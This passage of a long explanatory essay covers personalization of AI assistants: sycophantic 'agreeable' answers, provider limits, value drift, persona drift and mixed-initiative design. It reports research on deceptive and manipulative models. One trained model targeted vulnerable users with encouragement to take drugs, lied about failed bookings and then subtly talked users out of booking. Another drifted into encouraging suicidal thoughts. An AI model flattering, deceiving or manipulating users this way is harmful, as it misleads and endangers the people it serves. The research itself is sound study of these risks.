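fixed costs ÷ (profit per sale × days open) = 14,000 ÷ (3.50 × 25) = 160

The plan assumes half that number, so the café would lose £7,000 a month.

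| Part of the answer | Gentle | Blunt | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You've costed this carefully, and that makes the main problem easy to see." | "This plan loses money." | "This is a great plan, and you're ready." |
| Finding | A loss of £7,000 a month at 80 sales a day | A loss of £7,000 a month at 80 sales a day | "Sales may take a little while to build." |
| Advice | Don't sign the lease until the plan shows a way to reach 160 sales or cut the costs | Don't sign the lease until the plan shows a way to reach 160 sales or cut the costs | Sign the lease before someone else does |

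The gentle and blunt answers differ only in the first row. A user could reasonably prefer either, and would make the same decision with either one. The agreeable answer changes the finding and the advice, which makes it sycophantic even though the user asked for it.

Order and prominence matter because a gentle answer could report the loss only in its last line, after eight compliments. Pulipaka and colleagues count this as a failure of clarity. To grade how serious a sycophantic answer is, their judge also checks whether deleting its most flattering usable sentence would change the recommendation. The failure is minor if the recommendation would stay the same, and more serious if it would change, because flattery has then taken the place of a judgement.

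A setting meant to change a model's manner can also change its judgement. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small models personas that varied in agreeableness. More agreeable personas tended to validate users' opinions more, but the strength of the effect varied widely between models. Naveed and Fain's mildly agreeable instruction might seem to affect only manner, but it cut accuracy under pressure by 15 points. It also included a direction to look for reasons why the user might be right, which concerns judgement.

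The labels on real settings can also make it unclear whether a setting changes the assistant's manner or the content of its answers. OpenAI says that a ChatGPT personality only guides how the assistant communicates, but it describes the "Candid" preset as giving "honest feedback" and pointing out risks and gaps. If presets affect only manner, ChatGPT should report the café's losses just as clearly with the "Friendly" preset. A user can check this by submitting the same plan several times under each preset.

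Agreeing on request is sometimes legitimate. A user who asks for a leaflet in favour of rent control, or a sales pitch for the café, has chosen the side and knows that the result will be one-sided. A standing instruction to agree is different because it also covers questions where the user wants the truth.

### What providers let users change

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. An explicit request, or an inference from context or a user's history, can override guidelines, which are the weakest rules. Users can override some stronger defaults only by asking explicitly. OpenAI adds that customization and personalization in ChatGPT should never override any rule stronger than a guideline. It also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and rules out uses of its models that manipulate people or undermine their autonomy.

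*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its own models, lets users change several defaults. Users can ask Claude for blunt or harsh feedback, for crude language, or to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided nothing indicates that they are at risk. These requests change which answer is best, but not the standards for judging answers. Claude may choose what to emphasize and may frame bad news with compassion, but it should not mislead people, even with a white lie. Under these rules, the café owner could get the gentle or the blunt answer, but not the agreeable one.

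Both documents state what the companies intend, but models' behaviour can fall well short of such intentions. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, found high rates of sycophancy in recent models that were given no accuracy instruction.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that companies should not set these limits alone. They propose three tiers. Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, model providers would add their own, and users would tailor the assistant within what remains. They see benefits in personalization but want the first two tiers because a model fitted to one person's preferences can still harm that person or others.

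Later work has mostly built on this position. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) discusses risks such as echo chambers and unequal access, and calls for technical and operational safeguards. Unequal access is a particular problem for explicit settings because people who know how to write "treat my claims as hypotheses" get a more critical assistant, while those who have never opened the settings keep the default, however agreeable it is.

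### Are such limits paternalistic?

Adults who want flattery, know it is flattery and accept the consequences may resent a company that withholds it. People are free to choose indulgent friends and newspapers they agree with. The company also has commercial interests, and no special authority to decide when a user needs correcting.

People usually defend overriding someone's choice by saying that the choice harms others or was made without the relevant facts. Both apply here to some extent. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery also harmed the other person in the quarrel, who was less likely to get an apology. The café owner who chose "always encourage me" did not yet know about the £7,000 monthly loss, so they had not agreed to it. Participants who called a sycophantic chatbot objective did not know they were being flattered either.

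The limit can also be light. Pulipaka and colleagues score firm advice as acceptable, but count it as a failure if the assistant refuses further help until the user follows that advice. An assistant could report the loss clearly once, then help with the lease if the owner decides to go ahead. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, and that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

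This answer is stronger for the café than for rent control. Anyone can check the café's arithmetic, but people who agree on the evidence about rent control may still weigh tenants' security against new construction differently. A provider that insisted on its own verdict about rent control would impose a political view on its users. It has a better case for insisting that users who ask whether rent control works see the main evidence on both sides, unless they asked for only one.

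## Can adaptation change what users or assistants value?

Settings and providers' limits both take a user's values as given. But months of conversation might change those values, as well as the values the assistant shows. Researchers have to study people to learn whether users' values change, and test models to learn whether the assistant's do.

### Which self should the assistant satisfy?

"Give people what they want" is a clear goal only if the assistant can't affect what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her current one. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might soothe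 her worries about health until she enjoyed fast food without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this change beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues describe a person at each moment by a state that covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how the person scores each of the assistant's actions, and those actions can change the state. In their simplest example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him n conspiracy theories in a row earns a total of

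−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

which is positive from the third one onwards. Whether the assistant should do this depends on whose scores count.

| Whose scores count | What the assistant should do | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if it has at least three chances | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him at once | It ignores every objection he had beforehand |
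| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | If he had started as a believer, the assistant would have to keep him one |
| Those of a Bob who has reflected properly | Whatever that Bob would want | Somebody has to decide what that is |
| Those of every Bob he could become | Leave him alone, because the possible Bobs disagree | It often forbids the assistant to do anything |

Even judging an assistant by the user's initial values doesn't rule out influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and then has to keep him at it even though he hates it, because his earlier self wanted it. Training an assistant to ignore the future doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Bob, whose conversion is rewarded only later, but only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait,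 which is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the assistant impractically cautious. They designed their examples to make the rules fail, so the examples show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen. They don't treat all influence as bad, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots to change. They define influence by comparison with how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing, which is hard to determine in practice. For example, a supporter of rent control who loses interest in it over a year of chatting may have done so because they bought a house, not because of the assistant.

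### What people do and what they say they want

An assistant can also misread values that never change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right guess.

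Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts only system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. After each post or video, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to system 1, which moves on to the next item before system 2 can decide to stop. If the user otherwise stays for as long as system 2 wants more, the average number of items in a session works out as

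1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term counts the items that the user wanted on reflection (system 2), and the second counts the rest. With q at 0.8, the user wants five items on average. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the session from six items to 14 without adding any that the user wanted. A platform that judges by time spent would count this as an improvement, until users who foresee the wasted time stop visiting. Someone who stays up asking a chatbot for one more story about bad landlords may also be reading stories they don't want on reflection, and an assistant that infers a taste for such stories would supply more of them.

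This is theory, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found a similar gap among 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what the user would engage with. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Yet users wanted to see the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18.

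The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, which favours asking people what they want over inferring it from their behaviour. But almost all of the hostility it removed was aimed at the user's own side, and it also showed fewer tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore confirm people's views even more than ranking by engagement does. This narrowing may be avoidable, since it did not occur when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. They had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and they measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in people's views.

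### A toy model of drift

A toy model shows how small effects could add up. Its numbers are invented to make the logic visible and do not come from data. Let x be a user's view of rent control, from 0 for firm opposition to 1 for firm support. Each answer expresses a position a on the same scale, and the user moves a tenth of the way towards it:

new x = x + 0.1 × (a − x)

The user starts at 0.60.

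| How the assistant answers | User's view after 100 exchanges |
|---|---|
| Always 0.02 beyond the user's current view | 0.80 |
| Exactly at the user's current view | 0.60 |
| At a fixed setting of 0.60 | 0.60 |
| At a fixed setting of 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, each exchange moves the user by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, but the assistant's position moves too, so the user never catches up. Pure mirroring, in the second row, causes no drift, but it doesn't correct the user either. If the evidence justified a view of 0.40, the user would still be at 0.60 after 100 conversations.

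A fixed setting prevents runaway drift by pulling the user towards one point. This pull is harmless only while the setting suits the user. Suppose the user chooses 0.60 and later moves to 0.40 after talking to a neighbour who builds flats. If the setting stays at 0.60, ten exchanges bring the user back up to 0.53.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies a similar rule to recommended content, modeling each new opinion as a mixture of the old one and the latest recommendation. In its simulation, users' interests polarized. In another version, the recommendations didn't affect users' opinions, and the system's estimate of users became accurate. A system that repeatedly adapts to users and observes them can therefore either learn their opinions or change them, depending on whether those opinions respond to its recommendations.

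### Drift in simulations

An assistant might learn to go further than the user's own view if training rewarded it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When those users asked political questions, the model learned to infer their opinions and agree strongly with them, however extreme the opinions were.

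In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs, and only 2 per cent of them rewarded the model for encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training. Safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but in a booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began subtly talking users out of booking at all.

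The study shows how personalization can hide harm from tests of average behaviour. It doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because the users were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give such feedback.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider a loop that involves many users at once. People tell a model what they believe, the model learns from them and repeats it, and they take the repetition as independent confirmation. They then hold the belief more confidently, and the model learns that too. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system each try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The system gives weight λ₁ to what each person reports, and each person gives weight λ₂ to what the system reports. A weight of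 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

When an assistant learns from only one user, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires at least one of the weights to exceed 1. Lock-in is therefore harder to produce than when an assistant learns from many users, unless the assistant does little more than repeat what the user says. Qiu and colleagues point out that people's fact-checking and the model's independent sources would also work against lock-in, but their equations leave these out.

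Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had absorbed the copies' own views. On all four topics tested, the copies ended up near one extreme. Data from real users were less clear. In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Variety also tended to fall after model updates, but when the researchers followed frequent users individually, only two of six measures showed a significant effect. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. A narrower range of topics could also mean that people had learned what the chatbot was good for, without changing their beliefs.

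### What happened to real people's views

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) tested how much a chatbot could change people's views in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot and asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue covertly against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight more weeks, these users' views had shifted 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single open argument with a chatbot shifted another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

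The chatbot had few chances to make its hidden arguments. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views shifted no more. The effect therefore did not accumulate steadily with more conversations, as it had in the toy model.

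The experiment also suggests how long the toy model's 100 exchanges might take. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week, with one exchange on the economy in each relevant conversation, would need more than ten years to reach 100. A tenants' organizer who discusses rent control with an assistant every day would need about three months. If drift occurs, it is therefore most likely on the few subjects a person raises constantly.

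However, Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued against people's views, whereas an assistant that has inferred a user's politics is more likely to agree with the user. People may resist being contradicted but welcome agreement. Opinions about a single policy may also change differently from deeper values.

Shorter experiments differ on how long changes in values last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of up to ten minutes shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with reading AI output without interacting. The shift had faded by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot made people's moral judgements of particular cases stricter or more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. This second chatbot was trying to persuade,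 so it may have given people arguments they could remember, whereas the conversation in the first study may only have changed what was on their minds. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who makes a decision during the conversation.

There is little evidence that personalization increases changes in what users or assistants value. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people each either read a language model's statements on a controversial topic or debated the topic with a model. Their self-reported opinions hardly changed overall, but both people and the model shifted their stances more when the model had information about the person.

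Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants what is acceptable to do with a chatbot, before and after the five days of conversations about relationships. Participants became more likely to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship or care from a chatbot and to share intimate information with one, with the largest increase for sharing intimate information. The personalized groups did not change more than the unpersonalized group on any of these questions, and they ended up less approving of seeking advice from chatbots. Personalization doesn't seem to have caused the general change. Being asked the same questions twice could explain part of it, since everyone in the study used a chatbot.

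*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which includes a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, reports that support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose that support. The trial varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not personalization. None of these experiments gave people an assistant that inferred their views and leaned towards those views for months, so gradual drift remains a plausible risk that nobody has properly measured.

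### Does the assistant's character shift?

The values an assistant expresses can change much faster than a person's. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' tool choices in practical tasks changed in line with their stated beliefs.

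In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in models' activations, the internal numbers that steering alters. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the models' ordinary answers. The difference is a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual character as an assistant.

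They tracked this measure through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on this scale, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. The model's character thus depended mostly on what the user had just said, which suggests that changing the subject could bring it back.

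*ContextEcho* (2026) found less stability in coding. It tested 23 models on a very long coding session and found average shifts of −0.15 to +0.83 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour. In one example, a model committed to Python after a 1,242-turn session, but when its context contained filler text instead, its response expressed no preference. The sessions were far longer than the conversations in Lu and colleagues' study, and *ContextEcho* measured wording instead of activations, so the results may be compatible. A preference for Python also matters much less than a change in moral values.

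These shifts don't seem to grow without limit. In *ContextEcho* they often appeared early instead of building up steadily. *AMEL* (2026) asked models for a judgement after 5 to 50 earlier ones that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". It found that the influence of the earlier judgements did not increase with their number. The paper also cites other research in which drift stabilised.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models keep the values they are assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier findings that instructions can lose force within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because they make up a shrinking share of the context. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that result came from LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values,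 and even under strict scoring only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4 per cent of Gemma-4-E4B's drifted from their early positions. These low rates are encouraging for explicit settings, although the conversations were simulated and the scoring scale had only five points.

Most of these studies measured how far a model moved from its starting point, not whether it moved towards a particular user. Two findings give more direct evidence that models move towards users. *Beyond One-Way Influence* found larger shifts when the model had information about the person, and inappropriate agreement rises when models receive a matching profile.

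Developers can limit the shift by intervening in the activations. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, changes the activations h only when they fall too far from the assistant's usual character:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. In two of the models, capping several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assigned a dangerous role, without lowering performance on tests of general ability. Capping keeps a model close to its default, so it wouldn't correct a default that is too agreeable.

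Starting a new chat removes the old conversation from the context, which should end a shift that depends on it. Summarizing the conversation may not be enough, since the shifts in *ContextEcho* persisted after software replaced earlier text with a summary. Memory can also carry an inferred view into a new chat, and a shift could become permanent if the assistant learns by updating its weights.

### When settings hold people in place

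An explicit setting gives the assistant a fixed reference point that users can read, but it also ties the assistant to what the user wanted when they wrote it, which may have changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at the start and keeps serving them. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a student who writes "I'm a committed supporter of rent control, so don't argue with me about it" may still be getting one-sided answers years later, and may never see an argument that would have changed their mind.

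Asking users to review their settings from time to time would catch outdated ones. It wouldn't necessarily work for someone whose view the assistant had helped to entrench. For example, if Bob has come to believe in conspiracy theories, he will gladly renew his request for them.

How quickly settings become outdated probably depends on what they cover. Most of the people Kirk and colleagues recontacted after two years still agreed with their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. This suggests that preferences about an assistant's manner last, but the descriptions were not political commitments, so the finding may not extend to those. A setting can also specify a procedure instead of a conclusion. For example, "Give me the strongest objection first" works equally well for someone who supports rent control now and opposes it later.

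## How can inference and user control be combined?

Settings can keep applying what people once wrote after it has gone out of date, and unchecked inferences can change the answers people get without their knowledge. Mixed-initiative designs try to avoid both problems by having software infer what a person seems to want and giving that person a say in what happens next. The designs differ in who proposes a change, who approves it and who can undo it.

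| Design | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, ask or do nothing | The software | The software when it is confident, the user when it is not | The user, afterwards |
| Suggested customization | The software | The user | The user |
| Editable profile | The software | Nobody, because the profile takes effect at once | The user, by correcting it |
| Asking only about risky actions | The software | The user for risky actions, the software for the rest | Often nobody, as with a sent message |

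### Act, ask or do nothing

Maes and Kozierok's email agent had one threshold for making a suggestion and a higher one for acting without being asked, and users set both by feel. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) shows how to calculate such thresholds from the benefits and drawbacks of each choice. The method uses expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

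Suppose a user has cut two long answers short, and the assistant must decide whether to shorten its answers from now on. Let p be the probability, given this evidence, that the user wants that. Each action has one value if the user has this goal and another if not, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its expected utility is

p × value if the user has the goal + (1 − p) × value if not

The values below are invented for illustration.

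| Action | Value if the user has the goal | Value if not | Expected utility | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p | 0.73 | **0.76** | 0.79 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p | **0.82** | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Asking never scores 1, because the question interrupts the user, but it never scores below 0.7. Doing nothing is best until p reaches about 0.43, where its score, 1 − 0.6p, falls to the score for asking, 0.7 + 0.1p. Asking is then best until p reaches about 0.78, and above that the assistant should act. An assistant that couldn't ask would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.625.

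The thresholds depend on the stakes. A wrong guess about how to treat someone's politics may be so much worse than any other outcome that the others are all worth close to 1. Suppose acting is still worth 1 if the user has the goal and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.95 either way, and doing nothing is worth 0.9 if the user has the goal and 1 if not. The assistant should now ask when the probability that the user has the goal is between 0.5 and 0.95, and act without asking only when it is higher. In Horvitz's account, the threshold for acting also rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when they are in a hurry, because a missed chance to help then matters more.

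Horvitz applied the method in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated from a message's text how likely the reader was to want a calendar entry, using a classifier trained on about 500 messages that called for one and 500 that didn't. When the estimate was high enough, LookOut filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it couldn't work out the day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, on the principle that software should do less when its inferences are uncertain. Users could change the values behind the thresholds, set the thresholds themselves, or switch to a manual mode in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon.

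The paper explains how to build such a system, but it is weak evidence that people are better off with one because it doesn't compare LookOut with a simpler design. A chatbot would also need defensible values to put into the formula. These are harder to set for a chatbot's answers than for a calendar entry, which someone either wants or doesn't. A supporter of rent control may enjoy an answer that leaves out the best objection, so if a developer measured value by how much users liked the result, the formula would favor flattery.

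### What went wrong with the Office Assistant

Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated helper best known as a paperclip, appeared in Office 97 and became notorious for interrupting people. Part of its technology came from Lumière, a prototype that Horvitz and others had built at Microsoft Research. Lumière estimated from a person's recent actions how likely they were to need help. It opened a small window only when that likelihood passed a threshold, which the person could raise or lower with a control in the window. If they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared.

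According to Jameson, the product that Microsoft shipped used fairly simple rules instead of Lumière's method to decide when to offer help, and these rules took no account of how skilled a person was or how willing to be interrupted. Jameson thinks the resulting distractions gave people a distorted impression of what adaptive help could do.

The Office Assistant is therefore good evidence against badly timed offers of help, but it wasn't a test of the method Horvitz recommended. Its failure also doesn't show that Lumière would have succeeded. Jameson points out that software often can't recognize a person's goal when their actions aren't leading towards it, and better timing wouldn't solve that problem. A chatbot that asked "Shall I remember this?" after every personal remark would repeat Microsoft's mistake, even if its guesses were accurate.

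### The software suggests and the user customizes

Maes and Kozierok objected to user-written rules partly because people must first notice that a rule would help. Software can instead detect when a change would help and let the user decide whether to make it. Thomas and Krogsaeter presented an early example in 1993, an extension of Microsoft Excel called Flexcel. *Design, implementation and evaluation of an adaptive user interface* describes how Flexcel analysed a person's use of the program and suggested changes. People could, for instance, create a menu entry for a frequent action that normally required a tedious series of choices. Another component commented on the changes people made themselves.

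In *Adaptive, adaptable, and mixed-initiative in interactive systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bradford, Al Omar (2009) reviews several systems that combine inference with user control. Flexcel announced suggestions with a sound and a blinking icon, but some of the 13 people who tested it had trouble starting to customize. When Eager, an assistant for Apple's HyperCard program, detected a repetitive task, it highlighted in green the buttons and menu items it predicted the person would use next. Once satisfied that the predictions were right, the person could click once to have Eager finish the task. New users generally understood Eager without instruction, but they were uneasy about giving up control.

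In *Design and evaluation of an adaptive icon toolbar*, Debevc, Meyer and Donlagic (1996) took a similar approach to the toolbar in Microsoft Word. According to Al Omar, the suggestions significantly improved people's performance on one of two tasks.

Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2007), in *Supporting Interface Customization using a Mixed-Initiative Approach*, gave a fuller comparison. Their system, MICA, added suggestions to the version of Word in which people built a small Personal Interface and could switch to the full one. It suggested adding a function only if

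time saved on that function > time added to all the others

Suppose a table button in the Personal Interface would save 30 seconds of switching, but the extra clutter would add 0.2 seconds to each of 100 other selections, or 20 seconds in total. MICA would suggest the button because it would save time overall. It showed its suggestions, highlighted in yellow, only after the user had chosen to customize, so it never interrupted other work.

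Twelve people followed step-by-step instructions for editing documents, once with customization suggestions and once without. Eight of them customized both times, and seven of those eight preferred having suggestions. They spent 66 seconds customizing with suggestions and 95 without. With suggestions, their total time also fell from 30 minutes 19 seconds to 28 minutes 6 seconds, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

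The suggestions changed what people chose. People added 96 per cent of the functions MICA recommended when they saw its suggestions, but only 78 per cent of those it would have recommended when they didn't. Without suggestions, more of their additions were also functions MICA would have left out. However, approval can become automatic. Five people used an "Accept All" button for some of their customizing, and one of them then had so much trouble remembering what she had added that she reopened the customization screen seven times without changing anything.

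The researchers gave MICA information in advance about which functions the tasks required and how well each person knew them, so the experiment tested the effect of good suggestions, not the software's ability to produce them. A chatbot that suggested "You seem to prefer short answers. Make this a setting?" would have to infer that preference from the user's behaviour.

### Four designs side by side

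Al Omar also ran one of the few experiments to compare all four designs. Sixty people, in four groups of 15, looked for products on a shopping website. In the adaptive version, software moved frequently and recently chosen products up the lists. In the adaptable version, people arranged the lists themselves. The mixed-initiative version combined the two, and people could lock a list to stop the software from rearranging it.

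| Version | Average time per search | Time spent customizing | Errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 180 s | None | 92 |
| Adaptable | 107 s | 25 min 42 s | 19 |
| Adaptive | 95 s | None | 35 |
| Mixed-initiative | 75 s | 6 min 58 s | 12 |

The mixed-initiative version beat the adaptable one on all three measures in the table. Its advantage over the adaptive version was smaller than it looks, because the search times exclude the seven minutes people spent customizing. It saved 20 seconds per search, so people needed about 21 searches to make up that time, but each person did only nine in the main test. The versions also differed in ways other than who had control. For example, the software had already removed some irrelevant product lists from the mixed-initiative home page to suit the task.

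A second experiment, on menus, was less favourable to the mixed-initiative design. Thirty people used menus of 17 items and another 30 used menus of 29 items. With the short menus, people took an average of 48.7 seconds to make 50 selections in the adaptable version, which they could arrange themselves, and 57.1 seconds in the mixed-initiative version. With the long menus, they took 70.1 seconds in the adaptable version and 66.0 in the mixed-initiative one, but this difference was not significant in either round of the test. Of the 30 people who used long menus, 13 liked the mixed-initiative version best, compared with only five of the 30 who used short ones.

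The fastest long menu, at 60.1 seconds, promoted the items a person used often and then let the person rearrange the menu. It also shared control, although Al Omar uses "mixed-initiative" only for a menu that made people choose whether to see recent or frequent items. That choice was extra work, and some people forgot to make it. Sharing control helps when the software takes over something tedious, but can hurt when it gives the user one more thing to manage.

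### User models that people can edit

Suggestions let people approve a change, but people may also want to see the assumptions about them that led to it. The computer scientist Judy Kay calls a user model "scrutable" if people can examine what it contains about them, find out why, and correct it. A list of saved memories can come close to this because its entries are ordinary sentences. But a language model may also make inferences about the user that aren't written down anywhere.

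In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed users part of what a chatbot had inferred about them. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model that is now far out of date. A panel beside the chat displayed the estimates and updated them during the conversation. Users could fix an attribute at a different value and have the answer rewritten through activation steering, which changes the model's activations directly.

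Nineteen people used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). Participants rated their wish to see the estimates 6.11 out of 7 on average, and wanted the controls almost as much. Several preferred a button to repeatedly typing out their circumstances. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the model had inferred, although one participant said that if the estimates existed anyway, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

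The controls also exposed stereotypes that an ordinary chat would have hidden. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the same change made the chatbot say there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered them before. Three people reported more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. People tended to trust the chatbot more when its assumptions about them were right, but discovering these stereotypes lowered their trust. The lower trust was a benefit because it matched how the chatbot behaved.

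Most of the participants were students or researchers, so others might find the panel harder to use or more upsetting. The panel also covered only four attributes, which did not include a user's opinion of rent control.

### When an agent should ask

A wrong guess can do more harm when an assistant sends messages or makes bookings for its user. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how often such an agent should ask for approval. 450 Americans supplied real information about themselves, including details they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An agent then wrote on their behalf in a simulated group chat about work or a family trip. One version asked for approval before every message, one never asked, and one asked only when a detector found sensitive information in a message. The agent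 had access to all of the person's information, only the parts they were willing to share, or none.

Giving the agent everything raised privacy concerns and lowered trust, but both effects were smaller when the agent asked selectively. People also felt more in control when it asked selectively than when they approved every message, though they actually had less control. Concern and trust were similar whether the agent always asked or never did.

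Selective questions may also have helped people notice leaks. Among people who were asked selectively, 68 per cent correctly identified whether the agent had revealed sensitive information, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved every message and 58 per cent of those who approved none. With about 150 people in each group, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people check every message they approve.

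Selective questions depend on the detector's accuracy. The detector raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. People who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent less. In a real chat, some people would never learn that a private detail had been shared, so they might keep trusting the agent.

### Confirming before remembering

Chatbots could apply the same idea to memory by asking users to confirm an inference before keeping it. Zhang and colleagues' result supports asking about only some inferences, though it concerns messages to other people. People also seem to want a check when a preference is uncertain. In Dey and colleagues' study, human judges rarely favoured simply acting on such a preference.

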